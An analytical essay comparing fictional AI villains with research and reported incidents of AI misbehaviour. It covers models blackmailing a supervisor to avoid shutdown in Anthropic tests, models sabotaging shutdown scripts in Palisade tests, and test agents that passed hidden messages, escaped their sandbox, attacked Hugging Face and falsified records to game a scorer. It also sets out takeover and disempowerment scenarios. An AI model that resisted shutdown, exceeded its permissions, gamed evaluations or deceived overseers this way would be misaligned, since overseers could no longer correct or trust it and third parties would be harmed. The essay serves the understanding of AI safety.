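This result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can reverse it. The machine must know about the switch and care only about the task, so that it loses nothing by disobeying. Disabling the switch must also take little effort and work reliably. If half of all attempts failed, and people turned the machine off at once after a failure, an attempt would be worth only 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. And the task has to depend on this particular machine. If another one would finish the job just as well, the first would have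 no reason to disable the switch, because it would get 10 either way. HAL does have a reason, because the two men who would carry on without him don't know what the mission is for.

*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), an article from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project in Utrecht, raises a serious objection to the theory. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only among chess positions. Giving the program more computing power won't make it consider its electricity supply, because power cables are not among the moves it searches. This is right about chess programs and is a good reason not to worry about them, but it applies less to a system whose work gives it access to its own off switch. HAL controls the doors and the air, Skynet controls the missiles, and in Palisade's tests o3 could edit the script that would shut it down.

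In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's second claim, asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards keeping one's desires unchanged, as Bostrom had suggested, and also biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open. He did not find the rest of Bostrom's list, and he thinks the biases give only weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. That seems a fair limit on Bostrom's theory, which explains why a machine might resist being shut down but doesn't predict extermination without further assumptions about the machine's power and goal.

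### When a machine would leave the switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, analyzes a case with the opposite result. The robot in its model wants whatever a particular human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

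Suppose the robot's plan would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that disabled the switch and acted would do 4 worse on average than one that waited, because it would not be using what the human knows.

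This example assumes that the robot is really aiming at the human's good but is unsure of its plan, and that the human knows better and can answer in time. Waiting is worth less if she sometimes gives the wrong answer, but in this example the robot should still wait as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is. With these odds, it can tolerate her being wrong up to 40 per cent of the time. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of its plan would ignore anyone who erred more than 1 per cent of the time.

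HAL illustrates that last case well. He tells a television interviewer that no computer of his series has ever made a mistake, and the Humanities Institute's plot summary calls him overconfident. A machine that is sure it is right has no reason to treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is wrong. Skynet's operators panicked and tried to shut it down. If Skynet had been unsure what they wanted from a defence system, their panic would have been evidence that it had misunderstood them.

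The two calculations differ in the machine's goal. A machine that aims to finish its task loses by being shut down, while one that aims to do what people want, and allows for the chance that it has misjudged this, can gain. Building the second kind is difficult because developers train modern systems instead of writing the goals by hand, and they have no reliable way to check which sort of goal has resulted.

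### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun think films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* have taught people to confuse intelligence with ambition. Their Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, defines intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but intelligence doesn't provide the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which made survival an instinct. Among our ancestors, who were social and often violent, intelligence also helped individuals win dominance, so we tend to expect intelligence and dominance to go together.

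Zador and LeCun point out that intelligent animals don't all seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is tied more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. They argue that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve, and so can serve whatever goals we choose. In their view, worrying about Skynet distracts people from weapons, lost jobs and failures in systems that people's lives depend on.

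Bostrom and Omohundro agree with much of this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes roughly the same claim, that intelligence doesn't supply the goal, and Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct. But the robot still protects itself, because it can't play chess otherwise. Zador and LeCun's points about elephants and testosterone don't bear on that argument.

In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Russell argued to LeCun that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would switch off a human who might switch it off, without any hatred or desire for power. LeCun answered that only a fool would give a very powerful machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that its makers could add new ones when they saw bad behaviour, much as societies add laws.

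By this point the disagreement had moved from instincts to how careful people will be and whether they can correct a mistake after making it. Omohundro's point about goals suggests that a capable enough machine might resist the added safeguards too. LeCun can reply that a sensible maker would add them long before the machine was that capable. The makers in the films are not sensible. HAL's planners give him contradictory orders, Skynet's operators try to shut it down only after giving it control of the missiles, and Nathan tests whether Ava can escape by giving her a way to do it.

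### Who is to blame when HAL kills

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed HAL's guilt in "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?", a chapter in the book *HAL's Legacy* (1997). He began with a 1981 newspaper clipping about a robot arm in a Japanese factory that had crushed a repairman who had not shut it down properly. Machines often kill workers, and Dennett thought this death made news in Philadelphia only because the public imagined that a robot might have a mind and so might commit murder.

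A killer can have a guilty mind in the legal sense without passion or remorse. Dennett argued that purposes and beliefs are enough. He thought some computers already had simple versions of both, such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. He argued that Deep Blue deserved the credit for that win, not its programmers, who could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. But it was not a candidate for moral blame, because it had no thoughts about anything except chess.

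Dennett thought that a morally responsible agent must also have beliefs and desires about its own and other people's beliefs and desires. HAL, as the film presents him, seems to qualify. He guesses what Bowman and Poole are planning, hides that he knows, and waits until one of them is outside the ship. So HAL could be guilty of murder without any malice in the ordinary sense.

The people who gave HAL conflicting orders still share the blame, as would a manager who gave an employee two orders that can't both be obeyed and nobody to report the problem to. HAL might also claim self-defence, but that claim is much weaker for the deaths of the three sleeping men, who had not threatened him. Dennett's account is useful because it separates questions that killer-robot imagery treats as one. A machine can cause a death without having a mind, it can have purposes without feelings, and its makers can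 be at fault in either case.

### What viewers remember

People often remember these plots as stories about hatred. SlashFilm's explanation of the ending of *Terminator 2* describes Skynet as "resenting humanity" and declaring war at once, and leaves out the operators' attempt to pull the plug. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* mentions the planned shutdown but also says Skynet decided to hoard the Earth for itself, which it doesn't do in either of the first two films. An essay in the archive of Rhizome, a digital art organisation, correctly says that Skynet became self-aware, its creators tried to destroy it, and it then fought back. The blogger skluug, who thinks Skynet is a fair comparison for real dangers, suspects that people confuse it with the machines of *The Matrix*.

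A few articles can't tell us what most viewers remember. A survey asking people why Skynet attacked would be easy to run and useful. The villain's role probably matters more than the dialogue. Walsh calls HAL one of cinema's greatest villains in *I'm sorry, Dave. I’m afraid I can’t do that*, written for an Australian film museum, and the American Film Institute ranked him thirteenth on its 2003 list of villains. The institute listed the Terminator as a villain for the first film and as a hero for the second.

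As with the robot rebellions, the complaint that the imagery shows the wrong causes is weaker for these plots than for the pictures taken from them. The plots do get important things wrong, though, including the sudden awakening. *Terminator 2* gives the minute at which Skynet becomes self-aware, which makes self-awareness seem to be the source of the danger. In the calculation about the off switch, a machine could change its behaviour overnight without any change in its mind. If the task is worth 10 and the chance of being shut down is 5 per cent, the expected loss is only 0.5, so it isn't worth disabling the switch at a loss of 1. If the chance rises to 40 per cent, the expected loss is 4, and disabling the switch is worthwhile. HAL turns on the crew soon after he reads their lips, because he has learned that they may disconnect him.

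The war against Skynet is also implausibly even. It lasts for decades, and the humans are winning when Skynet sends the first Terminator back in time. A machine that could outthink its makers within weeks should not need decades to beat survivors living in ruins, and it would be unlikely to send soldiers on foot. Reese describes camps where the machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies, and Shmoop's study guide *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* calls it odd that they didn't build machines for the job. The film needs a fight that people can win. Viewers who take the war literally may expect a dangerous AI to be an enemy they could shoot.

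The contest in *Ex Machina* is more realistic, since Ava wins by understanding Caleb. Nathan treats her success in manipulating Caleb as proof of true AI, but that conclusion is doubtful. A system could learn what lonely young men respond to without feeling anything, just as, in Caleb's example, a computer can play good chess without knowing what chess is.

| | HAL 9000 | Skynet | Ava |
|---|---|---|---|
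| Goal | Complete the mission and, in the novel, report truthfully while keeping a secret | Strategic defence at first; its later aim is unclear | Get out and watch people |
| Instrumental motive | Stop the men who plan to disconnect him | Stop people from pulling the plug | Escape before Nathan wipes her memory |
| Deception | Hides the purpose of the mission, and that he knows the crew's plan | Disguises Terminators as people | Feigns love for Caleb and causes the power cuts |
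| Consciousness | Calls himself conscious; Bowman says nobody can know whether his feelings are real | Self-aware, according to the Terminator | Nathan infers it from her success with Caleb |
| Malice | None in the novel; unclear in the film | None that anyone mentions | Hatred of Nathan; apparently none towards Caleb |
| Human error | Planners order him to hide the truth | Officials give it the missiles, and operators then panic | Nathan imprisons her and makes escape the test |

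## Do recent AI failures resemble the films?

Films about dangerous machines usually show some mixture of hatred, consciousness, revolt, deception, resistance to being switched off, and escape. If killer-robot imagery shows the wrong causes, these should be rare in real AI failures. By late 2026, language models had blackmailed people or sabotaged their own off switches in laboratory tests, and journalists had compared an attack on a real company to Skynet's. Duller failures were much more common.

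### Blackmail in an invented company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested language models by giving them access to an invented company's email. In the best-known test, a model could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

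Of the recorded cases, this one most resembles HAL, because a machine learns from a private conversation that people plan to disconnect it and acts against them first. But the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and they put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails. Anthropic acknowledged that this placement might have led the model to treat the affair as something it was expected to use. In a real inbox, both facts would be buried among thousands of unrelated messages. The 96 per cent blackmail rate is therefore not an estimate of how often office software blackmails people.

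The Jerusalem Post reported that the models behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real, which is evidence against the idea that they were only playing a part. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. A model's remarks may not reliably show what it has concluded, but these figures suggest that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

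Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. For Haiku 4.5, this is partly because Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and blackmailed people in almost no runs, but it still misbehaved in situations unlike its training. The researchers later found that a much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced a moral dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked as well. Anthropic says its audits still can't rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. But blackmail doesn't seem to be a result of greater intelligence, since models more capable than Claude Opus 4 no longer do it in this test.

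*Agentic Misalignment* was about agents that might turn on their employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes tests of the opposite case, in which the employer's interests conflicted with the law. The agents covered up fraud and violent crime on the company's behalf. The closest film character is probably Ash, the android in *Alien* (1979), who also does wrong by obeying his employer. He is willing to let the crew die because the company wants the creature brought home.

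### Resistance to the off switch

In Palisade's first tests, o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script. Palisade then tested 13 models more thoroughly. The philosopher David Thorstad reviews the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), as part of a critique of arguments about catastrophe. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that the next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway.

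The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When Palisade added a request to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade said that this instruction outranked every other one.

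The high rates are less surprising given that the models had been asked to solve maths problems and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered. Similarly, a decorator whose client's lights go off on a timer will probably override the timer to finish the wall.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether three leading models were resisting shutdown to preserve themselves. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared when the researchers explained how to let the shutdown happen, which was to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, that the developers were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. Similar news sets Ava against Nathan in *Ex Machina*, but these models accepted it and stopped. In this setting, they seem to have been resisting an interruption, not defending their existence. Anthropic's blackmail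 test does not contradict this, because the models in that test found out about their replacement and nobody asked them to accept it.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The maths problems involved no serious harm, Palisade studied only one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it. These are good reasons to doubt that the tests foreshadow Skynet. They are less reassuring about ordinary use, where instructions are often unclear. Even a 2 per cent failure rate would be bad for an emergency stop, which would fail 20,000 times a day if it were used a million times a day.

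### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, some unreleased, could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

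According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these were probably impossible, because not every flaw lets an attacker in. The agents kept trying to solve them and found a way to leave one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among those 198. Then they got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

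OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

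Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its hidden data, so they could have written down the solution to any task. But some had read the scientific paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include, and the break-in was part of that effort.

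METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Its evidence was the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and the solutions or attempts were for about 30.

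OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. The two explanations overlap, and METR's figures are uncertain because an AI model sorted the motives and METR did not have time to check the model's work closely. OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered. Still, it is well established that the agents were trying to get a pass mark.

OpenAI calls this reward hacking, and compares it with a well-known program that learned to go in circles in a boat-racing game, collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The agents' persistence and their habit of copying goals from one another made the reward hacking worse. OpenAI found that snooping around the test system and unauthorised messages had both already become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the snooping. One of its teams noticed the messages in late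 May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI's alarms detected the agents on 19 July, six days after they had lost access to Hugging Face. By then the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

### "Skynet Day"

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The next day was called "Skynet Day" in an Associated Press article on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station. The name suggests the moment in *Terminator 2* when Skynet becomes self-aware, but the agents did nothing new on 22 July, which was when many people read the news.

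The writer acknowledges that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", correctly gives its motive as self-preservation, and doubts that the director, James Cameron, meant *The Terminator* as a warning, since the idea reportedly came to him in a feverish dream. But the writer still treats the film as closer to a forecast than to speculation. The writer describes a breakout by a system that acted in ways its creators had not anticipated, and says that such films imagined people pursuing money and power until technology becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic". The agents were certainly strategic and problematic, but nothing in OpenAI's or METR's account shows that they became self-aware, and they were not trying to survive.

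The article appeared a month before METR and OpenAI published their findings, so the writer could not have known about the imaginary examiner. Its brief comparison with the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park*, which work out how to open a door, has held up better. An animal that learns to open a door to get food is dangerous even though it isn't at war with anyone.

### Did the models learn it from stories?

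Language models learn from text that includes many stories about hostile machines. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Anthropic's research, listed Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL among the things that might have taught Claude to blackmail. If this is right, killer-robot imagery may contribute to AI failures as well as mislead the public about them.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute this behavior to how the models were trained. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model acting on its own. In the researchers' account, when a model found itself in an unfamiliar position, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI to do in one. In a related test about sabotaging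 cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was writing a character.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. The models misbehaved less, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. When Anthropic combined such stories with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Good stories therefore help, but this doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction is the most likely source.

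Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote the additional documents about AI to match one set of scenarios and held back the other set to see whether the effect would spread to it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

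| Training text | Matched scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI clearly made the models better behaved. But the filter took out more than 9 per cent of the main training text, including general discussion of AI as well as of evil machines such as HAL, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction. Some of the removed text was written by researchers warning about AI, and their warnings may have had the same effect as the fiction.

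Adding more documents about hostile AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points, and not at all in the new scenarios. After all the models had the same further training as assistants, the one trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones and were tested on picking answers rather than taking actions. The evidence is fairly good that what people write about AI affects how models behave, and good examples seem to matter more than the absence of bad ones, but nobody has measured the share that is due to fiction.

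Stories are also a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found habits that its own training had rewarded, and an agent can learn to seek a higher score without having read about Skynet. Anthropic considered whether faulty rewards had similarly encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that gaps in safety training were mainly responsible. Both companies may be right, since they were explaining different behaviour in different models.

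### Failures with no film counterpart

Most people harmed by AI will never encounter an agent that blackmails anyone. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT had produced text that looked like case law, without any motive to deceive them, and they didn't check it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Such a chatbot is dangerous to someone who is considering stopping their medication and wants encouragement. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has the opposite fault, insisting that an antenna part will fail even after Bowman finds nothing wrong with it.

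Biased decisions can be harder to notice. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier. The researchers calculated that correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients chosen for extra care from about 18 to 47 per cent.

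Flattery and bias are more ordinary failures than the attack on Hugging Face, but a misspecified goal contributed to all three. The flattering system aimed for approval when people wanted useful advice, the biased system targeted cost when they wanted care for the sickest, and the system that attacked Hugging Face aimed for a pass mark when they wanted a fair measure of hacking skill.

Live Science's opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* draws a stronger contrast between film and fact. It predicts that AI will do harm mainly through cyberattacks, influence over people and hasty layoffs. It argues that a Hollywood-style war is unlikely because machines depend on electricity, cooling and technicians, and that in most scenarios cutting the power would stop them. That is true, but someone has to know there is a reason to cut it. At OpenAI, for example, the agents had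 been leaving messages for one another since May.

### How far the likeness goes

Of the features that films give killer robots, deception has the most evidence behind it. Besides the blackmail tests, the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked hard to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small trial falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. The deception was nearly always aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who took part, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases, an agent proposed malicious code under a misleading description. In *Ex Machina*, by contrast, Ava's target is a person, a lonely man she studies for a week.

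Agents have also escaped, in the sense that they got out of the closed environments OpenAI had put them in, but they left to find something that would help with the test. Early on 12 July a large group stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack faded. When Hugging Face shut out the rest, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

Models have resisted shutdown in laboratories, sometimes even when told not to, but in the Hugging Face attack some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. Several did so because they thought their own tasks were already lost. In *R.U.R.*, Čapek has Primus and the second Helena offer to die for each other to show that they have become human, whereas the agents were calculating the value of a test result.

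The agents organised themselves, divided up the work and knowingly broke rules. One noted that it had permission to attack only the test program, not Hugging Face. This was a sort of disobedience, but the agents had no grievance and made no demands. They kept working towards the score that OpenAI's test had set as their goal, rather as Čapek's robots go on digging coal.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted out of indifference, not hatred. Some wrote that the attack was unauthorised or risky, then carried on because it might help them pass. METR sorted the agents' reasons for joining the attack into seven kinds, none of which was hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

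We can't tell from this evidence whether any of these systems is conscious. On finding the message board, one agent wrote "OH MY GOD!", and another, deciding whether to sacrifice its run, mentioned what its gut told it. Such phrases are as weak a sign of feeling as the angry messages from Microsoft's chatbot, and a developer could just as easily train a program to deny having feelings. All the behaviour described here can be explained without consciousness, but that does not show that consciousness is absent. We can also explain a chess player's moves without mentioning her feelings, even though she has them.

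## Why are slow, collective AI harms hard to dramatise?

The attack on Hugging Face had attackers, a victim and a date, so journalists could write a story about it even when they got the motive wrong. Some of the harms that AI researchers fear most have none of these. If killer-robot imagery shows the wrong causes, its biggest omission may be structural risk, which has no culprit to show. This might help explain why hostile machines dominate coverage, if they do, since editors and screenwriters need something to show.

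### Harm without a culprit

AI researchers commonly sorted risks into deliberate misuse and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this draws attention only to the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the incentives and circumstances under which people build and use a technology.

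One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's poor vision, which would make the death an ordinary accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but Uber's engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

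A technology can contribute to a disaster even when it works perfectly and nobody misuses it. Some historians think European railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Other historians dispute this.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one person had behaved differently. If the risk would have been much the same, its cause is probably structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

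In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Calling the Uber case structural could similarly obscure the fact that the engineers, though under pressure, chose to switch off a brake.

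### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described two ways in which people might lose control. He meant them to replace the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. Vox wrote that the result would be creepier than the Terminator.

In Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario, machines get better and better at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force wants to prevent crime, but it can measure only reported crime, and it can lower that figure by discouraging reports. Institutions already do this sort of thing, and machine learning would make it worse because a computer can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that improve the figure. It is much easier to measure whether a machine got Bob to vote for Alice than whether it helped him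 decide if he should.

People would notice the early problems and choose better measures, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT. Eventually, Christiano thinks, fixing the measures would become too complicated for people and would be left to machines with measurable goals of their own. Companies would make their profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers made them believe that their money was changing the world. Many people would really be getting richer, so intellectuals would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something was.

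The other scenario, "going out with a bang", is closer to the films. Developers train a system by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because good scores lead people to rely on it. Testing for systems that seem nice could therefore select the ones best at seeming nice. These systems would remain useful until society depended on them too heavily to recover if they all failed together. Then, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, some would stop cooperating, the disruption would cause others to fail, and people would be left with powerful systems that they couldn't remove. This could also happen without destruction. For example, generals might find that their orders no longer have any effect.

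Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and that if AI improved quickly enough, his expectations would look more like the caricature he was rejecting. Readers have complained that his scenarios have little concrete detail, and he concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. That uncertainty is reasonable in a forecast, but a screenwriter has to choose specific events to show.

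On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that people could not simply change their minds after delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". There would be no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly the AIs, would oppose reversing the decision.

### Losing influence by degrees

In Christiano's whimper, machines pursue the wrong goals, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its users asked. They say economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. If it relied on taxes from AI companies instead,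 it would need this much less. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

The same reasoning applies to soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and to ideas, since an ideology that destroyed all its believers used to die with them. Kulveit and colleagues think machines could keep such an ideology going. Their small example of a pattern spreading through machines is the emotional personality in Microsoft's search chatbot that called itself Sydney. News stories about Sydney became training text for later models, some of which now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

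Remedies in one area could cause trouble in another. If AI took most jobs, the state could support everyone from the profits, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might have plenty of money and entertainment but very little say, or they might be unable to afford land and energy that machines could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They also report that workers' share of American national income had stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, so the process they fear had not yet shown up in that figure.

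In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a single event causes catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse. In her scenario for 2040, fake images and videos have made public argument nearly impossible, hackers have taken over household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. One attraction of her account is that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about human extinction could be worrying about the same process at different stages.

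Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Real frogs jump out when the water becomes uncomfortable, and the sociological critic Jedlička (2026) makes roughly that objection to both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the harm. He expects people who lose their work or autonomy to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost out because of it, perhaps long before the technology can do what they fear.

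Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that AI-powered surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it became effective, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Christiano similarly expects that a country that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily. These replies are strongest for a late stage, when the police are already automated and the companies already dominate. They apply much less to the years before that, when resistance would be easiest. Jedlička concedes, however, that even the machine-breakers he cites often had only a short-lived direct impact. If he is right about the conflict, though, slow disempowerment would be much easier to film, because it would have people on two sides.

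### An example with three insurers

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends heavily on market competition. For example, suppose that three insurers each cover a million homes. Each charges £300 a year per home and spends £290, including £30 on staff who check an AI system's proposed decisions on claims. The profit is £10 a home, or £10 million a year for each firm.

One firm lets the system settle claims below £500 without a check. An audit finds that the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff did, so the firm raises the limit to £5,000 and then removes it. Its costs are now £260 a home. It cuts its price to £280 and takes 100,000 customers from each rival. It makes £20 on each of 1.2 million homes, or £24 million, while each rival makes £10 on each of 900,000 homes, or £9 million, and expects to lose more customers next year. So the rivals drop the checks too. Competition brings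 the price down to £270, and eventually each firm again has a million customers and a profit of £10 million.

Nobody has done anything unreasonable, and customers are saving £30 a year. But a firm that brought back its staff would now spend £290 on a policy it sells for £270. The firms also stop training people to handle claims, since the job is disappearing, and let the system write the policies. The system learns that one exclusion saves a lot of money and draws few complaints, because hardly anyone reads that far. Some years later a river floods, and families on one street find that their insurance doesn't cover water that comes up through the floor. By then, none of the three firms employs anyone who can explain why the exclusion is there.

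A film-maker could show the flooded street but would struggle to find a scene in which somebody does wrong. In each meeting, a manager would present a chart showing that the last step had gone well. If one manager refused on principle to take the next step, her firm would lose customers until the board replaced her, and the street would still flood, so the risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

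It is also easy to fix in this simple case. A law requiring a person to check every claim would bind all three firms, the price would go back to £300, and each would still make £10 million. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that such laws may become harder to pass as firms get richer and officials rely on similar software.

### What a plot usually needs

Slow, collective AI harms are hard to dramatise because they have fewer of the usual elements of a plot: an agent who wants something, a moment of decision, a victim the audience can see, and some possibility of rescue. *The Terminator* supplies these within minutes, when a machine comes to kill Sarah Connor and a soldier comes to save her.

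| | Agent with a motive | Moment of decision | Visible victim | Possible rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's whimper | Many systems, each chasing a score | None that people would agree on | Few at first, since many people get richer | Better measures, while people can still design them |
| Christiano's bang | Hidden influence-seekers | The crisis in which they stop cooperating | Plenty, suddenly | Only beforehand, by depending less on machines |
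| Kulveit and colleagues | None needed | None | Perhaps nobody until late | Unclear |
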